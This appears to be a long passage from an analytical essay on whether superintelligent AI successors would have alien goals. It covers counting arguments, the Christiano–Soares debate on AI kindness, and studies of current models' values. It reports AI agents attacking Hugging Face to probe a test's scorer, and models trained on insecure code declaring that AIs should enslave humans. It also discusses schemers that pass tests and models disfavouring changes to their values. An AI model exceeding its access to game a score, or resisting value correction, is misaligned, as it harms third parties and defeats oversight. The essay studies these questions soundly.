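The near-miss rule first fails at 121. From 121 to 200 it accepts 20 sizes, of which four are wrong: 121, 143, 169 and 187. Near one million, about two in three of the sizes it accepts are wrong. A learner that had found the real rule would never fail. But the two learners give the same answers on every heap up to 100, so the examples alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

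More examples would help. If the Pebblesorters add a heap of 121 and mark it incorrect, the near-miss rule no longer fits. The learner could repair it by adding 11 to the list of forbidden divisors, but would then fail at 169. Each repair lengthens the list, and to be right about every heap up to a million, the list would need all 168 primes below 1,000. The definition of a prime number is much shorter than that. With enough varied examples, a learner that prefers simple rules should therefore find the right one. This supports Belrose and Pope's view, and something similar has happened in practice. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand edge, and it learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games corrected this.

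The method relies on someone knowing the right verdicts. Pebblesorters who were still fighting over whether a heap of 1957 pebbles was correct could not have labelled it reliably. If Biko's followers had done the labelling, they would have marked 91 as correct. A learner that aimed at primes would have lost a point, while one that aimed at pleasing Biko's followers would have scored perfectly. The people who rate an AI's answers also make mistakes, and when they do, training favours an AI that aims at their approval over one that aims at what they meant to approve of.

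### Answers to Belrose and Pope

Several people replied that the essay had refuted only a crude way of counting. Many settings of a network's numbers can produce the same behaviour, and simple behaviours tend to have more settings that produce them. A count of settings, unlike a count of behaviours, doesn't predict that networks will overfit, and someone could still use it to argue that most goals are bad.

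One commenter argued that counting possible goals and favoring simplicity are the same consideration. Helpfulness is only one of many possible goals, which could also involve aardvarks or abacuses. Similarly, a description of an AI that leaves its goal open is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and some accident of training will then determine the goal. On this view, a preference for simplicity gives no reassurance that an AI will have the right goal.

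Another commenter asked what counting possible goals adds once the argument relies on simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet we can be confident that it lands heads about 60% of the time. Similarly, training may make a good goal likely even if most possible goals are bad. Someone on the other side replied that the bad goals still far outweighed the good ones under every reasonable weighting he could think of. The first commenter answered that this reasoning seemed to rule out far too much, such as assistants learning from English examples to follow instructions in other languages.

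A different answer is that testing an AI on new problems wouldn't expose a schemer. A network that has overfitted at addition fails when given a new sum, but a schemer would get it right, because giving right answers is part of its plan. So the success of ordinary training on new problems shows that networks learn general skills, but it doesn't show why a very capable AI would use those skills for us. The commenter who made this point limited it to an AI able to understand its situation and plan around it, which the video-game program certainly wasn't. The commenter added that without such an AI, counting arguments would provide negligible evidence for doom.

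Another reader said that overfitting was once a serious problem and that engineers solved it by finding methods that avoid it. Their success doesn't show that it was wrong to expect trouble, and with a superintelligence people might not get several attempts.

The essay still removes one common argument for step 4. Listeners can't infer how likely a strange goal is from how many are possible, because the likelihood depends on what training favours. But Belrose and Pope don't show that training favours the goal developers intended over a slightly different one. Their evidence comes from tasks such as addition, where anyone can check the answer, and no one has a comparable way to check what the far future should contain.

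### The dispute over kindness

We can make progress without counting goals by looking at how humans, the only highly intelligent minds we know, turned out. In his 2023 discussion with Soares, Christiano did this for a modest trait he called kindness, which means giving at least a tiny share of one's resources to helping existing weaker minds get what they want.

Christiano thought it safe to say that humanity would give much more than a millionth of its resources to weaker creatures. People kill cows for gain, but not for arbitrarily small gains, and they care a little about what cows want. As he understood Soares and Yudkowsky, they saw a 90% chance that an AI would give less than a trillionth, and perhaps nothing. He found it striking that anyone could be so confident that AIs would be a million times less kind than humans, the only example available.

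These fractions are less trivial than they sound. The Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI could therefore use all but a billionth of that light and still leave more than twice what the Earth receives now. A trillionth would be about a 450th of the Earth's present sunlight, which is too little to keep the planet warm but around twenty times the energy humanity uses today. Christiano said that with kindness at the level of a billionth, he didn't think humans would even have to die.

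He also gave a reason to expect a little kindness in any mind with messy preferences. The more separate wants a mind has, the more likely it is that one of them involves other creatures. Selection would barely act against such a want, because it is such a small disadvantage. He therefore thought that whether a mind has one depends mostly on quirks of how the mind learns, and that nobody knows enough about those quirks to be nearly certain either way.

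People often object that human kindness is poor evidence about AIs, since humans chose to look for kindness because they happen to be kind. Christiano agreed that this would be a fair complaint if we predicted that AIs will like art because we do. Our own tastes would have led us to ask about art. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI will spare it, whatever its tastes, so he thought humans remain fair evidence, even if they are only one case.

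#### Yudkowsky's figures

Christiano summed up Yudkowsky's view as perhaps a 5% chance that aliens would be nice, and about 0% for AI. The first figure has support from a debate on 15 August 2023, Dwarkesh Podcast's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?*, in which the programmer George Hotz suggested that if aliens came here, we would be dead. According to a viewer's notes, Yudkowsky answered that it would depend on the aliens, and that knowing nothing else about them, he might give them about a 5% chance of being nice. The second figure is Christiano's reading of Yudkowsky. Someone who later reopened the discussion remembered a Twitter thread, but didn't have the link, in which Yudkowsky put kindness near zero for AIs trained by present methods but thought it somewhat common among evolved creatures. The two figures may not measure the same thing, because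 being "nice" in the debate seems to require more than a billionth of a star.

Yudkowsky listed about ten features of human history that helped to make people kind. For instance, our ancestors had to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and kinship, and used empathy to predict one another. He thought the list's length showed how special the human case is. Christiano drew the opposite conclusion. Most species would probably lack kindness if it came from a single rare accident, but if ten separate causes each contribute, an average species will probably have some of them or others like them, just as the total of ten dice is rarely very low. He could write a similar list for AIs, which learn to imitate people known to be kind and get rewards for appearing kind.

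#### Soares's reply

Soares granted that if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing weak minds in precisely the right way, there was a decent chance that people alive now would enjoy their future. But he doubted that an AI would do it in precisely the right way. It might grant people's wishes and leave all but the most careful to ruin themselves. If it set out to satisfy a baby, it would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. He thought that helping involves many such choices, and that an AI would probably make them differently from humans.

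He also denied that humans pass Christiano's test. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the money could instead help the fish grow into wiser creatures who understood friendship. The second use is so similar to the first, and so much better by his standards, that he would spend nothing on the first. Christiano thought this was a misleading picture of how values work. He thought helpers could avoid doing something a creature would find as bad as death without having a complete theory of its deeper wishes.

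Soares shifted slightly during the exchange, coming to think it at least somewhat plausible, with a chance above one in a thousand, that an AI with random goals would keep humans and warp them to suit itself instead of killing them. He also said he wasn't sure his own pessimism would go above 90%. By the end, their numbers were much closer than Christiano's opening complaint suggests, and they disagreed mainly about whether caring a little about someone usually means caring in a way that person would welcome.

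Others raised difficulties that neither had fully addressed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum they were writing on, expected the idea of kindness to stop making sense to a mind as it grew wiser. Modern people don't set aside resources for the sky gods their ancestors worshipped, and don't feel unkind about it, because they no longer think the idea describes anything. A superintelligence might feel the same about "the preferences of existing humans". Another participant answered that an AI with any kindness would foresee this and steer its own development away from it.

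Somebody else pointed out that although people spend money on animal welfare, they spend far more on meat, cheese and eggs. Similarly, an AI's tiny wish to help humans would do little for us if it conflicted with a larger wish. Christiano had set such conflicts aside because he was arguing only against the claim that an AI would be too indifferent to spare us.

Kindness in this sense concerns only people who already exist, which is the more important limit when judging a successor. An AI that kept everyone on Earth comfortable and turned every other star into squiggles would be kind, and step 4 would still be true of it. Christiano recognised this, and he thought Soares's wider claim, that concern for all minds doesn't arise automatically, was more important and easier to defend than the claim that AI would kill everyone.

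### Evolved aliens and trained AIs

Soares expects evolved aliens to be better successors than AIs because the process that shaped them was more like the one that shaped us. In the 2022 essay, he suggests that wide concern for others may arise when a creature depends on more than its close relatives, isn't clever enough to work out exactly which favours benefit it, and becomes powerful before natural selection has time to reduce its generosity. Some alien species would meet these conditions, though he guesses that most wouldn't be glad to see us.

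Soares points out that a species whose history and values resemble ours could do worse things than one with no interest in anything we care about, since cruelty requires some interest in suffering. He thinks the overlap makes aliens better on average, but says this is only a guess.

Soares's essay *Niceness is unnatural* explains why rewarding an AI for being nice might not produce the human kind of niceness. Kindness helped our ancestors form alliances, but a mind could do that in other ways, such as by having a reputation for honesty or letting its partners inspect its thoughts. The details of human kindness, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating cause anger, might also all be different in another mind. Soares suspects that empathy depends on how human brains work. If people use the same machinery to imagine another person's pain as to feel their own, imagining it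 will hurt. An AI with separate machinery for the two could predict our pain perfectly without feeling any itself.

His last reason is that a mind may change its values when it notices conflicts among them. Suppose an AI is considerate to anyone smiling in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. Soares compares this to a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but has a slight doubt about it, and eventually stops because of that doubt. The stronger feeling doesn't always win, so even a small difference in how a mind settles such conflicts could greatly change the values it ends up with.

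The four reasons show how an AI could fail to become kind, but not that it would. Soares says his specific examples are implausible and that he is using them to make a general point. The comparison with aliens also leaves out a point in AI's favour, which is that in the first stage of training, a language model learns almost entirely from human writing. An alien would not have learned from that writing, but it may have evolved as we did, whereas a language model comes from a very different process. Whether an AI would resemble us more than an alien would depends on whether goals come mainly from the process that forms a mind or from the material it learns from.

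The training text includes the words of saints and mass murderers, and a model trained only to predict text learns to imitate both. Later training rewards more considerate behavior. One participant in the kindness debate concluded that an AI built this way would by default be about as kind as humans are, and that further training could make it much kinder or much less kind.

Christiano thought one difference between evolution and training made kindness less likely in AI. Evolution shaped our feelings mostly before we were clever, and put little pressure on them once we could have replaced them with calculation. Developers keep training an AI while it becomes clever, so they might train its kindness away. This would happen only if kindness lowered its score. Kindness probably raises the score of an assistant rated by humans. It might well not do so for an AI that learned to run a business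 by competing against other AIs for profit, and Christiano agreed that long enough training on such tasks would eventually remove kindness.

### The debate since 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares took the pessimistic case to a general audience in September 2025. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), whose title abbreviates *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes the book's central claim that a superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques would kill everyone on Earth. Much of the book's answer to Christiano is on its website, in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*

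There they warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because it may act nicely for many different reasons, most of which would not lead it to keep people flourishing once it could reshape the world. They then suppose, for the sake of argument, that an AI does pick up a small wish for "free people getting what they want", but they think its other wishes would interfere. People who love nature might still remove malaria mosquitoes and flesh-eating larvae if they could, and an AI that loved humans might likewise want to change them in ways it considered improvements.

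Even without interference, the AI would have to interpret the wish. It could grant every request until somebody asked it to end humanity. It could hold people to the moral opinions of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many ways to care, not as forecasts.

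This is another counting argument, about kinds of caring, and Belrose and Pope's objection applies here too. The number of strange interpretations doesn't show that training would favour them. Human writing describes ordinary help millions of times and hardly ever mentions heaven for worms. The near-miss problem remains, because a version of caring that matched ours in every situation people had tested could still differ in situations that only a superintelligence could bring about.

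Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI could in theory have the single aim of doing what people mean, so developers wouldn't need to list every human value. But they regard giving an AI this aim as far beyond present methods, which adjust billions of numbers that nobody can interpret.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book's central thesis, that AIs will have preferences very different from ours, depends on an analogy with evolution rather than a testable theory. In the analogy, evolution selected humans for having children, but humans invented contraception. Christiano had earlier suggested that breeding is a better comparison, because developers can choose what they select for. He thought that if the smartest friendly humans carefully bred people for friendliness, this might fail only at a level far beyond present human abilities. One reader complained that the book spends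 a chapter denying this conclusion and that the chapter's online resources don't answer the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a breeder can judge a dog's temperament because the dog doesn't know what the breeder is looking for, while a very capable AI might know what its developers are looking for. But this reply assumes that the AI has already acquired aims it wants to hide.

*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay whose author was about to join the AI company Anthropic, accepts that the worry about alien motives has force but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do, mainly because developers don't need to build AIs whose long-term goals we would be happy to see them pursue with all their strength. An AI of moderate ability that helps with safety research can have some odd preferences without doing harm, just as a learner with the wrong rule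 about heaps is useful to people who never build one larger than 120.

This defence doesn't apply in the same way to an AI successor, which would by definition have the power to decide what the future contains. According to the essay, if a successor also pursued long-term goals as hard as it could, alien motives would be a problem, and even fairly minor flaws in humanlike motives might be. Training that is good enough for an assistant could therefore be much too risky for a successor.

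## Checking what the behaviour of current AI systems shows

Step 4 is a prediction about AIs that nobody has built, so nobody can test it directly. But if present methods tend to produce arbitrary goals, current language models might already show traces of them. Researchers have looked for such traces by making models choose between outcomes and by asking them about aliens. They have also retrained models on narrow tasks to see what else changes, and developers have found habits in their models that they didn't intend.

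All this is evidence about displayed values, the values a model expresses in its observable words and actions. Step 4 concerns pursued values, meaning what an AI would try to bring about if it had the power. A junior official who praises free elections may believe in them, or he may cancel them as soon as he becomes president. His speeches are some evidence about what he would do, but weaker evidence if his career depended on making them.

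### Making models choose

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have anything like a system of values. They collected 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed pairs of these descriptions to 23 models and told each model to choose one by replying only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, since a model may favour whichever option comes first.

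They then looked for a set of scores, or utilities, that would reproduce a model's choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance that the model picks x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap between the utilities into a probability, using the bell curve. If the two averages are equal, the model should choose each outcome half the time. If x is one point ahead and both variances are 0.5, it should choose x about 84% of the time. When no set of utilities fits the answers well, the model's choices have no consistent order.

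The fit improved as models got larger. One sign of inconsistency is a circle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of all triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. The utilities also predicted some answers that the models gave in their own words. For example, when asked which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

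Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked outright, it might deny valuing one country's people over another's. But people have these faults too. GPT-4o also discounted future money much as people do, with a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. Larger models generally disliked outcomes that gave AIs coercive power, though a few capable ones were exceptions.

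None of this much resembles an arbitrary goal such as building heaps of 91. The models' utilities also became more alike as the models became more capable, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlapping training text. If they are right, this supports Hanson's expectation that AIs will inherit much from humanity.

However, the method can only find preferences among the outcomes on the list. A Pebblesorter choosing between a parrot and a sum of money might answer consistently, but nobody would learn about its interest in primes unless some of the options mentioned heaps.

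Another test bears on whether a mind would keep its goals. The researchers added futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the model to rank these along with the other futures. The larger the model, the more it tended to dislike reversals of its strong preferences. Bostrom's argument that agents will protect their goals predicts this. But the models were only ranking descriptions, and Mazeika and colleagues say the result doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

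### Changing the task

The rankings in *Utility Engineering* held up when the questions were translated into seven languages or reworded. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) suspected that this test was too easy, because people usually encounter a model's values while it is doing a task for them. They had five models, from a small Llama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, compare 50 outcomes under five conditions. In four, the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In the fifth, it answered the question without a writing task. Each model made 122,500 choices.

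The overall order of the rankings was similar across conditions, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two conditions. World events such as nuclear war changed rank least, while outcomes involving animal welfare, human life and the AI's own preservation were the least stable. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none under the other three conditions.

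Trhlik and colleagues also compared outcomes by dividing one utility by another. For a typical pair, the largest of the five ratios was 2.47 times the smallest. Mazeika's team used a different method to calculate the exchange rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, so that rate would not necessarily change by the same factor. They fitted a curve to each good, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives, and calculated what numbers of two goods would have equal utility. If two goods have the same a and their values of b differ by g, then one unit of the preferred good is worth e^(g/a) units of the other. A gap of 2.3a gives ten lives for one, while a gap of 1.4a gives about four for one. A moderate change in the utilities can therefore change the exchange rate a great deal, which makes it a poor guide to what a model would do with real lives.

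Inconsistency of this kind doesn't prove that a model has no values, since people are inconsistent too. In a survey in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), people facing difficult dilemmas leaned slightly towards breaking a moral rule, with an average of about 57%. Framings that stressed consequences, emotions or relationships each pushed them further towards breaking it. They were told to go with their first intuition, and might have been more consistent with more time.

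A more serious difficulty is that Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a new task changes a model's preferences or only its prediction of what the user expects. A model writing a Reddit post may be predicting what a Reddit user would say. If so, the experiment measures how well the model imitates different writers, and its answer to the bare question may also be an imitation.

One way to test a model's stated preferences is to compare them with what it does. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models about their preferences, then watched them move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. The models' statements reliably correlated with their behaviour, though more closely in some models than in others, and disturbing the set-up changed the responses. The correlation makes it less likely that the stated preferences were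 empty talk, but a model gives up very little by choosing the topic of conversation it prefers.

Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to a model's own experiences, such as being berated by users, instead of to imaginary states of the world. According to a review, *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), they trained simple detectors to predict these utilities from the internal states of twelve models, and found that more capable models ranked the experiences more coherently. They call what they measured "functional pleasure and pain" and take no position on whether the models are conscious. A cosmopolitan therefore can't learn from these utilities whether a successor would resemble the contented sorters or the unfeeling machine.

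### Narrow training and villains

A small amount of training can change a model's conduct in areas the training never touched. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes models trained on examples in which an assistant gives users code with security holes and doesn't tell them. In conversations that had nothing to do with programming, these models sometimes gave harmful advice or declared that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a class on security. The code in those examples was just as insecure, so the apparent betrayal of the user seems to have mattered more than the code.

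This is a recognisable human villain, or perhaps a villainous computer from a film. Nobody has reported a model that learned to write insecure code and then began to care about the number of stones in a nest. A plausible explanation is that human writing contains many characters who both cheat people and want power, so rewarding a model for one trait also brings out the other.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the idea that the bad character draws on what a model has already learned. They describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, because a model may answer one question like a villain and the next decently. The internal activity that a question produced in a model before the narrow training helped predict how badly the model would answer it afterwards. This fits the explanation, but it may also be that some questions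 simply invite bad answers and the activity reflects this. They also tried several training schedules for one narrow task, but none produced a model that learned the task equally well and behaved better elsewhere.

Good conduct can also spread from a narrow set of training examples, so that models behave more safely on subjects the examples don't cover.

These experiments count against the most literal version of step 4, in which training goes slightly wrong and leaves an AI that cares about squiggles. They are less reassuring about AI successors, because a villain, unlike a paperclip maximizer, has the interest in suffering that cruelty requires. With enough power, a mind that wanted to dominate people could produce a future worse than an empty one. However, the models that said they wanted this were only answering questions, and they behaved so inconsistently that it is doubtful they had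 a single aim they would have kept to.

### Goblins

A habit of mentioning goblins may be the closest thing in a commercial AI to a taste for pebbles. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how the company's models began to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. Such references rose again with GPT-5.4.

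The investigators found that replies to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot made up 2.5% of all replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Such mentions were nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy replies as in others. OpenAI had used a reward during training to make this personality playful. When the investigators compared answers to the same problem, the reward gave higher scores to those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets.

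OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, yet the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly through a loop in which the reward favoured playful answers, some of these mentioned goblins, and some of the model's own answers then became examples for later training. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model mentioned goblins even more often. For its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing the model to avoid mentioning them.

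This resembles the story of the barn-painting AI that comes to like bright colours, and it happened at OpenAI, one of the most experienced AI companies, which took months to find the cause. No outsider seems to have checked OpenAI's own account, but the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing mistake.

The goblins show that a reward can leave behind a preference, in a loose sense, that its designers didn't choose. They are a habit of style, still far from a final goal, and nothing in the report suggests that a model ever planned ahead to mention a goblin or gave up anything to do so. They are also human material, common in folklore. OpenAI caught this preference because users could see it and a computer could count the words, but a word count would not reveal an odd preference about what to do with a galaxy.

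### Asking models about aliens

A few people have asked models the kind of question that the parables raise. *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* reports tests from early 2026 of whether models would side with the norms of the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for a larger cosmic community. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, and ECL is the idea that distant civilisations might cooperate without contact because they reason alike.

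The tests used 30 stories about possible futures, which language models had written based on science fiction, fantasy and indigenous myth. For each story, a model had to choose between answers that prioritised human welfare, reducing suffering, or following the cosmic norms. The models answered first without guidance, then again after being given a "constitution", a long statement of principles based on a 90% probability that the cosmic host exists. According to the project's page, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, six imaginary delegates with different moral philosophies had shaped these principles, and the author varied how many votes the cosmic host's delegate had.

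Without guidance, hardly any model favoured the cosmic norms. Claude Opus models chose them in 3–7% of cases and the GPT models in 0–11%. Claude mostly put human welfare first, and GPT put suffering first. Of these models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic norms most often, at 18%, but it ranked them last in 66% of cases.

With the constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's figure rose to 35%, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose by only 3 percentage points. Most of the tests ran the 30 stories three times, giving 90 answers, so 3 points is about three answers. In one story, the constitution had the opposite effect. Several models that had accepted the cosmic answer now rejected it because it meant tolerating the suffering of trillions of simulated minds, and the constitution also put preventing severe suffering first.

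A third set of principles tested whether Gemini 3 Pro was following the argument or just reacting to talk of aliens. It left out the aliens and kept only general reasoning about what policies many different agents could accept. This moved the model even further, by 25 points. The result is some evidence that the model was responding to the reasoning, but these principles also left out the priority on preventing suffering, which may have made the earlier shift smaller.

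Long conversations gave similar results. When two copies of Claude Opus 4.1 debated the idea, the copy meant to be sympathetic had mostly conceded after about twenty turns. Even Gemini tended to defend its grandest proposals by saying they would help our own civilisation survive. The author calls this "persistent anthropocentrism dressed in cosmic language".

When asked what should happen to the universe, current models mostly give answers that a human moralist might give. This is perhaps unsurprising, since their developers train them to show concern for people, and the author thinks this safety training explains a good part of the resistance. None of the available answers was as strange as filling the universe with heaps. Language models also wrote the stories, so the tests may partly measure how one model completes another's science fiction.

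Gemini's flexibility raises a problem that is missing from the parables. Biko's machine pursues heaps of 91 regardless of its instructions. If a successor's priorities changed with a few pages of instructions, it would have no fixed goal to welcome or reject, and the future would depend on who wrote the instructions.

### Agents that study their scorer

Much recent training rewards models for completing tasks that a program can mark, and the mark itself could become an AI's goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to investigate. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the marking program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

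A high score is a good candidate for an arbitrary goal. A very powerful AI that pursued a high score for its own sake might seize the computer that stores the score, guard it against everyone, and spend its remaining resources making sure the score never fell. Bostrom's machine that endlessly recounts its million paperclips behaves similarly. A galaxy full of equipment for protecting a score would be as worthless to a cosmopolitan as one full of squiggles.

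But a student who breaks into an office to read the marking scheme usually wants a degree, and wants the degree to get a job. Likewise, the agents were presumably interested in the scorer because they wanted to pass. They may have wanted to pass for some further reason, or simply because they took passing to be their assignment. METR judged why they attacked Hugging Face, but not whether they wanted a good score for its own sake.

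The incident is therefore better evidence that agents can pursue a score at other people's expense than that a score is their final goal. Harming people this way is bad enough, since the paperclip maximizer also kills people only as a means to its goal. Anyone who thinks the agents fixated on scores as an ordinary means to some other end still has to explain what that end was and why respect for other people's property didn't outweigh it.

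### Two readings of the evidence

On a hopeful reading of this evidence, models trained on human text have acquired human-like values, along with human faults. The models rank outcomes in a broadly familiar order and discount the future as people do. They act like villains when training pushes them that way, and even their most pointless habit comes from folklore. On this reading, if the same process produced our successors, we might have to worry about tyrants and cheats, but the parable of the pebble-sorters would not apply.

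On the other reading, a network trained to imitate human writing and then rewarded for agreeable answers would display human-like values whatever it would do with far more power. Like a learner that has judged only small heaps, all correctly, it has never faced the cases where its rule might differ from ours. Models' stated values already differ from their choices. GPT-4o, for example, denies the national biases that its choices reveal. On this reading, the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of what reward training produces than any number of polite conversations.

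The second reading is hard to refute because almost any behaviour could be a display, and that counts against it. Its defenders should say in advance what they expect to see. Belrose and Pope would add that a model's habits may have no hidden goal behind them. But the first reading has passed only low-stakes tests. The human-like preferences are a reason to doubt that present models secretly want something like paperclips, but a much weaker reason to trust a successor after long training on tasks marked only by a program.

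Researchers could look for evidence of whether AI agents really care about people or only display concern. They could put the agents in simulations that give them more and more control over other people's lives. If the agents really care, they should keep respecting others' wishes as their power grows. If the concern is only a display, it should weaken once the agents can get what they want without anyone's approval.

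It would also help to test what a model will give up to pursue an apparent goal. If a model took a slower route through a task in order to mention a goblin, even when nobody would read the result, it would have something closer to a goal than to a habit. Agents could also be given good reason to believe that no one would record their score. If they wanted the score as a means to something else, they should then pursue that other thing directly. If they kept trying to raise the score, the case for calling it a final goal would be much stronger.

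METR has asked for investigations that would help with the same question. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to know whether developers can trace an agent's misbehaviour to particular rounds of reward training, and whether the agent would have done worse things in other circumstances. If the habit of attacking scorers came from a few faulty rewards, developers could remove those rewards and see whether the habit disappeared, as OpenAI tried to do with the goblins. If the habit came back after each repair, this would suggest that reward training itself encourages it.

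Evidence from inside the network could help where behaviour is ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues trained detectors that could partly recover a model's utilities from its internal activity, and the detectors worked better in larger models. Researchers could alter that activity and see how the model's behaviour changes. If one alteration changed its choices in essays, conversations and long tasks, the utilities would be guiding its actions. If it changed only the answers to questions about values, the utilities would look more like part of a performance.

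In all these tests, a capable model may recognise the simulation and behave as its developers would like. Researchers can measure how badly this misleads them by training a model to have a secret final goal, such as making heaps of 91, and asking a separate team to find it. If such teams usually succeed, their failure to find an arbitrary goal in an ordinary model is some evidence that it has none. That evidence would apply only to models about as capable as the ones the teams had practised on.

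## Applying the results to three possible successors

People may have to decide whether to give an AI power before researchers can establish its goals. A parable can help them decide, but only if they compare the outcome it describes with what would happen if they refused. How much it helps also depends on the kind of successor. A pattern-maker covers galaxies with one design and feels nothing. A civilisation of strangers consists of sentient minds with varied goals that mean little to humans. A near-copy is an AI that learned from human text and shares many human values, but with mistakes.

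### What a successor has to beat

Let a future guided by reflective human values, meaning what people would want after long and careful thought, be worth 1. Let an empty universe be worth 0 and the successor's future u. If people turn the successor down and hold out for the better future, they get it with chance p. Otherwise they get some other future, worth f. On average, holding out is worth p + (1 − p)f, so accepting the successor is better only if

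u > p + (1 − p)f

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that holding out works half the time and that failure leaves an empty universe, so p = 0.5 and f = 0. A successor then has to be worth more than 0.5. A pattern-maker worth 0 falls below that threshold, while strangers worth 0.8 exceed it.

Suppose nobody can tell which of the two they are dealing with. If q is the chance that the supposed strangers are a pattern-maker, accepting them is worth 0.8(1 − q) on average. This is more than the 0.5 expected from holding out only if q is below 37.5%. If holding out works more than 80% of the time, people should refuse even when they are certain that they are dealing with the strangers.

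The parables push u towards 0 for anyone who had left q out, but they don't help anyone estimate q, p or f.

Refusing may only postpone the same outcome, because another company could build a similar AI a few years later. In that case f = u, and holding out is better whenever p is above 0 and u is below 1. Even a 1% chance of the better future is then worth waiting for, provided that waiting is free. If it costs c, holding out is better only if

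p(1 − u) > c

If p is 5%, people should accept a loss of up to 0.01 from waiting when they face the strangers, and up to 0.05 when they face a pattern-maker. The parable still matters here, because waiting is worth five times as much with a pattern-maker.

Some people will reject this way of deciding because they won't gamble with the whole future, however good the odds. The scale also covers everything that could happen in the reachable universe, so the deaths of everyone alive today barely change an outcome's value on it. In the discussion of *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano estimates a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, and someone could refuse for that reason alone, without working out u.

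### The pattern-maker

If u is 0, accepting makes sense only when holding out would be worse, on average, than an empty universe. If success and failure are equally likely, f would have to be below −1, so failure would have to be further below an empty universe in value than success is above it.

Even 0 may be too high. A reader of Christiano's 2018 essay on good successors pointed out that pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well. A superintelligence that doesn't care about suffering might build worker minds that feel pain, if such workers were the most efficient. The universe could then be full of suffering even if the superintelligence itself were unconscious. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, answered a similar worry in another discussion. He thinks suffering that arises as a by-product would probably be small compared with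 the good that the same computers could produce if someone used them for that purpose.

Extinction might not leave the universe empty either, because aliens could eventually use the galaxies we left behind. Greenblatt therefore guesses that a misaligned AI in control would be somewhat worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilisation, though he also guesses it would be considerably better than nobody ever making much use of those galaxies. Another of Christiano's readers concluded that an expanding AI with no moral value would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed us all, because the AI would take resources that valuable alien life could have used.

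Soares's 2022 essay with Bensinger includes his estimates bearing on both u and f. In a table, he estimates the probabilities of seven kinds of outcome, from strong utopia to strong dystopia, with a conscious and an unconscious "meh" in between. The table covers humans who succeed in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want, humans who never build it, a randomly chosen alien species, and misaligned AI. He calls the numbers rough and unstable, and he didn't derive them from a model. He also writes that he expects building superintelligence to result in a "valueless wasteland" by default, which puts u near 0.

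If humans never built superintelligence, he gives a 50% chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower us and a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens would, which leaves 20% for humans keeping control of their part of the universe. The 30% partly reflects his wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He thinks a random species of evolved aliens would probably make something better than an empty universe, so by his estimates never building superintelligence has an f above 0.

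But he still ranks aliens well below humans of ordinary intelligence who kept control. He describes the choice as between "really quite a lot of the alien ant-queen's will" and a little badly organised fun, and would choose the fun, though without much confidence.

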